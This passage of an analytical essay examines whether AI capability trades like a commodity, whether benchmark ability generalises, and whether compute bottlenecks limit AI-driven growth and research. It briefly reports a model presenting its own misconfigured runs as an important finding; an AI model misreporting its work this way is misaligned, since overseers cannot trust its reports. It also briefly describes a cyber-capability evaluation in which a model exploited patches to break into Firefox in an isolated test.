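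The delay is weak evidence that chip-hours can't be a commodity. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has spoken warmly of a compute market that "will power the intelligence economy" (Kutler, 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'*). Traders also have other ways to bet on rents, such as an index that the blockchain project Injective launched in October to track rental costs for five Nvidia chips (Bulusu, 2026, *Injective launches 'Super Intelligence Compute Index' tracking GPU rentals*).

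Futures on tokens are a further possibility. The CFTC mentions them, and the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, proposed them in its response to the consultation. It argued that data centre operators lose money when rents fall, while AI developers and companies that run models for others lose money when token prices rise. The two prices are connected, since

$$\text{chip cost per token} = \frac{\text{rent per chip-hour}}{\text{tokens per chip-hour}},$$

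but better software can double the number of tokens from each chip and halve the cost of a token while the rent stays the same. A token contract would also have to specify which model produced the tokens, or at least how good it was. An exchange can read the type of chip off the label, but it has no equally simple way to grade a model.

### How buyers choose between models

The best evidence on whether buyers treat models as interchangeable comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. It checks many of the patterns against data on firms that use models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It compares model quality using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

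The paper reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Their share of spending was probably far smaller, since 30% of tokens sold at a tenth of the price of the rest would bring in only about 4% of the money.

Buyers who cared only about price and the benchmark score would not behave like this. Some buyers must have needed closed models for work that no open model could do, but most demand was for models well short of the best. Even the 90th percentile of usage, ranked by model intelligence, was well below the highest level available. So many buyers probably chose a closed model when an open one had a similar score. They may have wanted reliability, speed, legal protection or abilities that a single intelligence score leaves out.

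The cost of checking could also explain a lot. Suppose a buyer checks each attempt at a job, throws away the failures and tries again until one passes. On average, a good result then costs

$$\frac{\text{model cost per attempt} + \text{checking cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

In a hypothetical case, an open model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a closed one costs $10 and succeeds 70% of the time. If an engineer spends $40 worth of time checking each attempt, a good result costs $82 with the open model and about $71 with the closed one. If checking is free, it costs $2 and about $14, respectively. A model can therefore be 90% cheaper per token and still cost more per completed job, because when checking is expensive, a small difference in quality on the buyer's own task can outweigh a large difference in price.

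Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price:

$$\varepsilon = -\frac{\%\ \text{change in tokens}}{\%\ \text{change in price}}.$$

Their preferred estimates of price elasticity are just above one, so a provider that cuts its price by 10% gets a little over 10% more use. The estimates come from day-to-day price changes among companies that host the same model, where tokens should be most like a commodity. In a textbook commodity market, a seller who undercut its competitors by 10% would take nearly all their customers. Buyers therefore don't treat even these suppliers as interchangeable, at least from one day to the next.

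The long-run response could be much larger, since few developers check prices daily. Hosts also differ in speed, reliability, and how much text they accept at once. A host may also cut its price because it is losing customers, which would hide part of the effect of the cut. The researchers say they cannot fully remove this sort of problem.

New releases give a better idea of how readily buyers switch between different models, which the elasticity does not measure. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly took usage from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately taking much usage from other models. If models were close substitutes, a successful new one should have taken customers from all of its competitors.

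Firms also concentrate their usage on one model. In any given month, more than half used only one. The share using several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. The researchers interpret the remaining usage as experimentation.

This is weaker evidence against interchangeability than it looks. Most households buy all their electricity from one company, even though electricity is the same whoever sells it. A firm might use one model because it is uniquely good, because switching is inconvenient, or because the alternatives are so similar that a second would add nothing. Azure also didn't sell Anthropic's models during the study, so a firm that used OpenAI's models there and Claude elsewhere could appear to use only one model. A better test would be what firms do when they lose their usual model,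 as foreign users of two Anthropic models did for 18 days in June 2026.

### What OpenRouter data miss

OpenRouter's customers pay a fee for a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more willing to switch than most buyers. Their reluctance to treat models as substitutes is therefore stronger evidence that models are not interchangeable. But OpenRouter's data don't cover people who use chatbots, firms that buy software subscriptions, or developers who buy directly from a model's maker.

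The 30% figure also excludes organizations that run open models on their own machines. An intelligence agency with secret files has good reason to do this, so open models could be more important to governments than to OpenRouter's customers. The data also end in December 2025, and shares in this market can change a great deal in a year.

Token counts are an awkward measure of market share because, for the same number of questions, a model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens than one that answers directly, and so registers a larger share.

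### The case that tokens are becoming a commodity

Some of the same data support the view that AI capability can be traded like a commodity. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of using models as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. During 2025, the number of available models rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies hosting them rose from 27 to 90. More than 20 companies hosted some of the open models. The most-used model usually stayed on top for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. The ten most popular models at the end of the study had only 20% of the market four months before the study ended, and none of them existed ten months before it ended.

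Routing makes switching even easier. OpenRouter can send each request to the cheapest or fastest host, and developers can name a fallback model in case their first choice is unavailable. A developer who uses these tools may neither know nor care which company answered a given request.

Another argument is that "good enough" tokens will drive out better ones. Each job has a level of quality beyond which a buyer gains nothing. As cheap models reach that level in one job after another, buyers stop paying for the best. Translation and role-play fit this pattern, since considerably less intelligent models dominate both. Programmers, by contrast, use models close to the frontier. Going by the checking formula, this is probably because somebody has to find and fix an error in a program, while an error in a role-play does almost no harm.

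However, the average price that buyers pay for tokens stayed roughly constant while the price of any given level of quality plummeted, which suggests that buyers spent the savings on better models. If good-enough tokens were driving out better ones across the whole market, the average price should have collapsed too. Open models also lost market share after August 2025. The market is most likely commodity-like for easy jobs and differentiated for hard ones, with the boundary moving toward harder jobs as models improve and buyers attempt more difficult work.

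Turnover among the leading suppliers is similarly ambiguous evidence that models are interchangeable. It shows that customers will leave a supplier, which is reassuring for a country worried about depending on one. But customers who leave because a better model has come out are not indifferent between suppliers. Routing is better evidence that hosts are interchangeable than that models are, because a router can switch hosts without changing the model.

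Whether a government can treat AI capability as a commodity depends on the job. It can buy tokens for translating tax forms from dozens of sellers, so losing one seller would be an inconvenience. But if only two models in the world can do a job, the government relies on whoever controls them, unless it can copy them or build its own.

### What a perfect market would show

Even if the CFTC approved every contract, all the indexes proved reliable, and an H100-hour became as standard as a bushel of wheat, only one supplier's chip-hours would become interchangeable with another's. That would not show whether the same chips can plan a harvest, win a naval battle and persuade an ally. CME also lists futures on milk, which has a limited range of uses.

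In a perfect market, a state could use compute for any purpose by selling its chip-hours and spending the money on ships or vaccines, as Norway sells oil and saves for pensions. But compute would then be only as useful as the money it fetched. The CFTC cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the AI compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, equal to 1.4% to 4.0% of American GDP. A country that rented all of it out would be considerably richer, but many countries have failed to get their way with others that were poorer by more than that. AI capability could determine national power only if it were worth far more to a state that used it than to one that sold it.

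## Does ability at one kind of task carry over to others?

A government choosing an AI model can look up the model's scores on published tests, many of which cover programming, mathematics and science. But the government may want the model to plan convoys or process asylum claims, and the scores are a good guide to how well it will do so only if ability at some tasks carries over to others. The reduction claim, which treats a country's AI capability as a single quantity, also depends on ability carrying over.

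Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now use similar statistical methods to study AI models.

### From many scores to one number

A common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which has six steps:

1. Test a set of models on a set of benchmarks, and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
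2. Rescale each column to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks.
4. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component.
5. Divide its variance by the total variance of all the benchmarks.
6. Repeat the calculation on tables of random numbers, to see how large a component chance alone would produce.

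If each pair of $k$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, one number accounts for 73% of the variation. With no correlation, it accounts for only 10%.

Factor analysis is similar to PCA but counts only the variation that benchmarks share. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) argues for using it because one erratic benchmark can dominate a principal component.

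Recent analyses of AI benchmark scores mostly find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied PCA to cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score.

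| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those in its data created since 2023 | About 50% |

The share is largest where the tests are most alike. The 23 cybersecurity tasks all come from one field, and the five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* exclude MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that had almost no correlation (0.04) with the programming test HumanEval. That low correlation could be due to chance, since the paper included correlations based on as few as five models. Epoch AI's figure is also rough, because many models had no scores on many of the tests and Epoch had to estimate them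 from similar models. Still, half the variance is much more than the roughly 3% that the average component would account for across 30 unrelated benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about how many further dimensions there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study from 2023 found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only a general one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can't detect an ability that none of the tests require. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, but nobody has done the same for AI.

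### Why scores can rise together without any transfer

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A general factor in AI could arise in a similar way. Suppose developers train three models on 1, 10 and 100 libraries, each with the same mix of mathematics and law, and that training on either subject doesn't improve performance in the other. The models might score 20, 50 and 80 on a mathematics test and 30, 55 and 80 on a law test. The scores would be perfectly correlated, and one component would explain 100% of the variance. But if a developer trained a fourth model on 100 libraries of mathematics alone, it would learn no law.

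Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that these figures depend on the choice of models. Some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models from opposite ends of that range will rank the same way on almost any test.

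Suppose that two benchmarks have a correlation $r$ with each other and that each has a correlation $q$ with the scale of training. Among models of equal scale, the remaining correlation is

$$\frac{r - q^2}{1 - q^2}.$$

If $r$ is 0.73 and $q$ is 0.85 (an invented figure), holding scale constant leaves a correlation of only 0.03. General ability could still be real, because more training might produce it and it might then raise all the scores. Holding scale constant would remove that effect too. Correlations across finished models therefore can't show whether training raises the scores through a general ability or raises each one separately. A better experiment would train a model on one kind of task and measure how its performance on other kinds changes.

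Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why a model's scores on different tasks rise together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, improving one underlying ability makes the model better at everything. In a contingent world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things.

Epoch AI's main evidence for the contingent world comes from what remains after it removes the general component. The second component, which is barely larger than chance would produce, gives high scores to models that are good at operating computers and acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional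 at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this only weak evidence. It thinks developers' spending on training data for particular industries is better evidence, because that spending would be harder to explain if general training were enough. However, specialized training might also improve performance on other tasks.

The case for wide transfer has become stronger in 2026. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI could not have trained the model on solutions to these problems, because nobody had solved them. In software, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days under one engineer's supervision, according to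 Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

Games allow a more controlled test, since developers can't train a model on a game that doesn't exist yet. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a test with the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly a decade old, and a sequel that came out this year. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The best human players win about 85% in the original and 95% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so Astra's higher win rate doesn't show that it is better at the new game, but it clearly wasn't relying only on what it had memorized about the old one.

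These results show that models can go well beyond the examples in their training, but mostly to tasks of a similar kind. A computer can check much of the work in both proofs and programs, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts at either and reward the successful ones. Success at both mathematics and software could come from one general ability or from two large training programmes. Success at either is not good evidence of ability at tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

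### Models with the same average

Even if one number explains most of the variation, two models with the same number can differ greatly in how useful they are to a particular user. Suppose model X has a 90% chance of success at one task and 50% at another, while model Y has a 70% chance at each. Both average 70%. X is better for a user who needs only the first task. But if a job requires both tasks, and success at one is independent of success at the other, Y is slightly better, because it completes the job with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ and X with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

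In general, if a model's chances on the two steps are $m + d$ and $m - d$, its chance of completing both is

$$(m+d)(m-d) = m^2 - d^2.$$

So for a given average, unevenness always makes success at both steps less likely. A user with access to both models can do better still by giving the first step to X and the second to Y, which raises the chance of completing both to 0.63. This matters for countries, which can use many models at once.

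The Epoch Capabilities Index can't represent the difference between X and Y. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and about 35 on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

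The formula uses the same value of $C_m$ for a model on every benchmark, so it assumes that capability has a single dimension. Two models with the same index have the same expected score on every test, and the formula treats any remaining differences as noise. Epoch AI's separate indexes for particular fields show that some of these differences are systematic. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering.

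The differences can be larger on real work. Epoch AI has tested models on jobs its staff do, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of colleagues.

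*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with averages of 65%. They were not tied on the index, where the November *Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the probability that Astra was more capable at 99%.

In November the pattern reversed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions of both models, which were roughly tied on the index. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

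The 17-point gap is large but imprecise. In a test with 11 tasks, a drop from 80% to zero on one task lowers the average by about seven points. The tasks also came from a single research organization. The two models finished in the opposite order on a different set of work tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering.

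A strong general factor is compatible with all these disagreements. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a general part, with variance $V_g$ across models, and a part specific to that test, with variance $V_s$. The correlation between two tests is then

$$r = \frac{V_g}{V_g + V_s}.$$

Across many years of models, $V_g$ might be nine times $V_s$, for a correlation of 0.9. General ability varies much less among the leading models of a single month, and if $V_g$ falls to half of $V_s$, the correlation is only 0.33. An overall index is therefore useful for judging whether a 2026 model is better than a 2023 one, but poor for choosing which of this month's leading models to buy.

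Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. An error like this can ruin a project even if every calculation is correct.

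Partial success may also be worth much less than its score suggests. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every output if a human had submitted it. But they removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Success rates are also low but rising fast on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on complete freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web applications. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

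### Which government tasks have been measured

Cybersecurity has some of the best public measurements of any task that matters to governments. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's separate cyber index in October. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, which put it six or seven months behind.

Epoch AI has also tested whether GLM-5.3 can carry out an attack. Software developers often publish security fixes before all users have received them, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 used this method to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an isolated test environment, for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Chrome. A state with only the weaker model could therefore carry out some attacks just as well as a state with the stronger one.

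Existing tests measure only part of administrative work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organize calendars, which also make up much of the work of a visa or benefits office. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But a form-filling test doesn't measure whether a model can decide which of two conflicting documents to believe, or when an applicant deserves an exception. Kan and colleagues left government out of their benchmark to concentrate on the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact.

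Military planning and diplomacy are much less closely related to the best-known benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks carry 80% of the weight in Epoch AI's general component, and they mostly test science, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games. None tests commanding troops or negotiating a treaty. Meta's Cicero system played the board game *Diplomacy* well against people in 2022, but Meta had built it for that one game. Armed forces may have tested models on their own tasks and kept the results secret.

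In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This standard excludes physical work and work with other people, which together make up most of what soldiers and diplomats do. A negotiation may also get harder when the other side has a better model, whereas the difficulty of a benchmark question doesn't depend on who else has AI.

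For comparing countries, it is safer to treat AI capability as a list than as a single number. If a country can use several models, its entry for each task $i$ is the score of the best one available:

$$A_i = \max_m a_{mi}.$$

A country with access to both X and Y can score 90 on the first task and 70 on the second, which is better than either model can do alone. If one country is several years ahead of another, it probably leads on almost every task that researchers have measured, so it makes sense to say it has more AI. If the gap is a few months, which country has "more AI" may depend on how much weight each task gets, and a country worried about a naval blockade would weight the tasks differently from one worried about an ageing population.

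Whether the world is deep or contingent matters most for the entries that nobody has measured. In a deep world, a country with the best programming models could probably turn them into good military planners with little extra work. In a contingent world, it would have the abilities that somebody had paid to develop, and companies mostly pay for what their customers want to buy. A government that needed a model to negotiate a ceasefire would have to find or create training data, which is much scarcer for ceasefires than for fixing software bugs.

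## Can more AI make up for a shortage of everything else?

A government that lacks training data for ceasefires may also lack welders, electricity or time. The claim that national power reduces to AI capability depends on whether enough AI can make up for such shortages.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if a producer can easily replace one with the other, and complements if it needs both. A bakery can heat its ovens with gas or electricity, but it can't replace flour with more ovens. The elasticity of substitution measures how easy the replacement is. Suppose input $A$ becomes 1% cheaper relative to input $K$. A producer that wants to keep costs down will use more $A$ for each unit of $K$, and the elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of $A$ to $K$ rises.

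An elasticity of zero means that the producer needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, and an infinite one means that they are perfect substitutes. When one input gets cheaper, the producer spends a smaller share of its budget on it if the elasticity is below one, and a larger share if the elasticity is above one. The share shrinks in the first case because the ratio of the cheaper input to the other rises by less than the price falls.

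### A hundred times as much AI

Let $A$ be the amount of AI work a country can use, $K$ all its other inputs, and $Y$ what it produces, which could be ships or vaccines. A standard formula with a constant elasticity is

$$Y = \left[aA^r + (1-a)K^r\right]^{1/r}.$$

Here $a$ is the weight on AI, and $r$ sets the elasticity, which equals $1/(1-r)$. (When $r$ is zero, the formula becomes $Y = A^a K^{1-a}$.) With equal weights and $K$ fixed at 1, output grows with AI as follows:

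| Elasticity | $r$ | $A=1$ | $A=10$ | $A=100$ | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.3 | 30.3 | No ceiling |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | No ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/A + 1/K}.$$

As AI grows, $1/A$ shrinks toward zero, so with $K$ at 1, output approaches 2 but never reaches it. Going from 100 units of AI to 200 raises output by half a percent. Doubling the other inputs instead would nearly double output, to 3.9.

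Cotra's estimate of how much extra labour it takes to speed up AI research assumed an elasticity of one. With a lower elasticity, the same speed-up would take even more labour.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to explain marginal returns, the amount that one more unit of an input adds. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. In the formula, when $A$ is 100, 1% more AI raises output by about 0.01% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 0.5% if it is 1, and by 0.9% if it is 2.

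Amodei expects five things to limit what even a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic for even a very capable AI to predict much further ahead than people can now.
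- Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that respected people's rights could not simply ignore them.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Few of these limits apply to a proof that a computer can check, but most apply to a new drug. Amodei still expects AI to speed up biology enormously. He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on money or equipment. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

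CRISPR is a good example of an advance that was delayed because nobody had thought of it. But examples picked with hindsight are weak evidence of how common such delays are, because nobody has a comparable list of discoveries that had to wait for better instruments, such as microscopes.

### Weak links

Economists who study growth have reached a more pessimistic conclusion by looking at what happened when computing became abundant. Desktop computers today have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

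Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links matter. Suppose that some set of tasks accounts for a share $s$ of GDP, and that machines become infinitely good at them while nothing else changes. With an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between tasks, GDP rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

In the worked example, where $s$ is one half and $\sigma$ is 0.5, this gives the ceiling of 2. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to GDP. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP and AI did all of it infinitely well, the gain would be under 20% with an elasticity of 0.3, 50% with 0.5, 238% with 0.75, and infinite with an elasticity of one.

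Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, citing a review of many studies that puts the average between capital and labour at that level, though some recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They also point out that computing power has become vastly cheaper since 2000 while the share of business income that pays for it has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%, as it should if the elasticity is below one.

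A forecaster can therefore expect AI to improve very quickly and the economy to grow only slightly faster. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this view, based largely on Jones's argument. But the estimates describe how machines such as lathes and office computers have replaced workers. An AI that can decide what to calculate would remove the weak link Jones gives as an example.

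### Chips and researchers

Research at AI companies offers a more direct test, because its main inputs are computing power and people. If the two are good substitutes, AI could keep speeding up its own research with a fixed stock of chips.

The most direct estimate comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. They then measured how the ratio of research compute $C$ to staff $H$ changed as wages $w$ rose relative to the price of compute $p$:

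$$\ln\frac{C}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}.$$

This gives an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it so much that its share of their costs grew.

The answer is very different if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. Whitfill and Wu's estimate under this assumption is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

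Neither figure is reliable. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. Their staff counts also include people who do no research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, infers from this figure that the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's job is at least 0.5. If the two were perfect complements and each originally took half the time, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, since researchers would have only twice as long for everything else. An elasticity of 0.3 would fit the eightfold rise only if AI had made coding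 about 114 times as fast and researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

Kwa estimates that eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, but speeds up overall progress only about 1.77 times because research also needs compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives labour even less weight, guessing that progress would speed up 1.75 times if researchers worked four times as fast. Some of the extra code may be padding or for projects that nobody would have bothered with before, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis. Still, gains in speed do seem to produce smaller gains in results. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

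The result also depends on the weight given to labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate from company spending that compute has about two thirds of the weight in AI research, which leaves one third for labour. With an elasticity of one, multiplying labour by 100 then multiplies research effort by only $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6. For research in the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. With that weight, the same increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 25.

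The formula may also overstate what AI can add, since it assumes that doubling every input doubles output. That assumption is reasonable for shipyards, since a second one can build another ship, but a second research team may only repeat the first team's discovery. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that doubling all research inputs therefore need not double the pace of progress.

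Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each one discovers. This would separate the effect of compute from that of other changes in the same years, which is hard to do with past data because software and compute improved together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, a model design that brings large gains when developers have a lot of compute and small ones when they don't. Some apparent progress in software may therefore have been due to progress in chips.

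### Bottlenecks can move

All these estimates assume that producers keep working in roughly the same way, but when they run short of an input, they can look for a method that needs less of it. A firm that suddenly hires a thousand people has to put them to work with its existing equipment. Ten years later, it may have redesigned its business around them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this argument to explain why long-run estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher than short-run ones, and adds that fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

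Forethought has a further objection to borrowing estimates from the rest of the economy. Taken literally, those estimates imply that unlimited AI labour could speed up AI software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100 without more chips. But economists often made them where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and an AI boom might change it by a factor of thousands. They also measured the effect of adding workers, whereas AI workers might be smarter as well as more numerous. Forethought guesses that the elasticity for AI research is between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, with equal weights, progress could reach at most about 32 times today's pace.

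AI researchers could get more out of a fixed stock of chips, for example by learning more from small experiments or developing methods that need less compute. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. But if progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, greater efficiency doesn't allow more of them, because the largest models grow too. Forethought replies that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

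Better AI can also change which tasks are bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that becomes cheaper to run from AI that can do new things. Cheaper AI only increases the amount of work done on tasks AI could already do. More capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, which raises $s$ in Jones and Tonetti's formula. With an elasticity of 0.3, increasing $s$ from a third of GDP to two thirds raises the maximum gain from under 20% to 60%.

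Jones and Tonetti also provide the best historical evidence that bottlenecks move. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. So most of the gain came from spreading machines to new tasks. The calculation relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step that they call "heroic". The gains also took 73 years to build up, so a similar process would be of little help to a state in a crisis.

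They forecast that if AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines across the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Both forecasts use an elasticity of 0.3, so the difference comes from how quickly machines improve and take over new tasks.

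Amodei expects AI to be heavily constrained at first but to work around many of its constraints over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. In a response on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader calls even this too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks cannot be bypassed. Such confidence would be hard to justify for bottlenecks in general, but some particular cases are easier to judge.

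### Vaccines and artillery shells

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months. Most of the remaining time went on tests and trials. In one trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, researchers had to wait until enough people caught the virus to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

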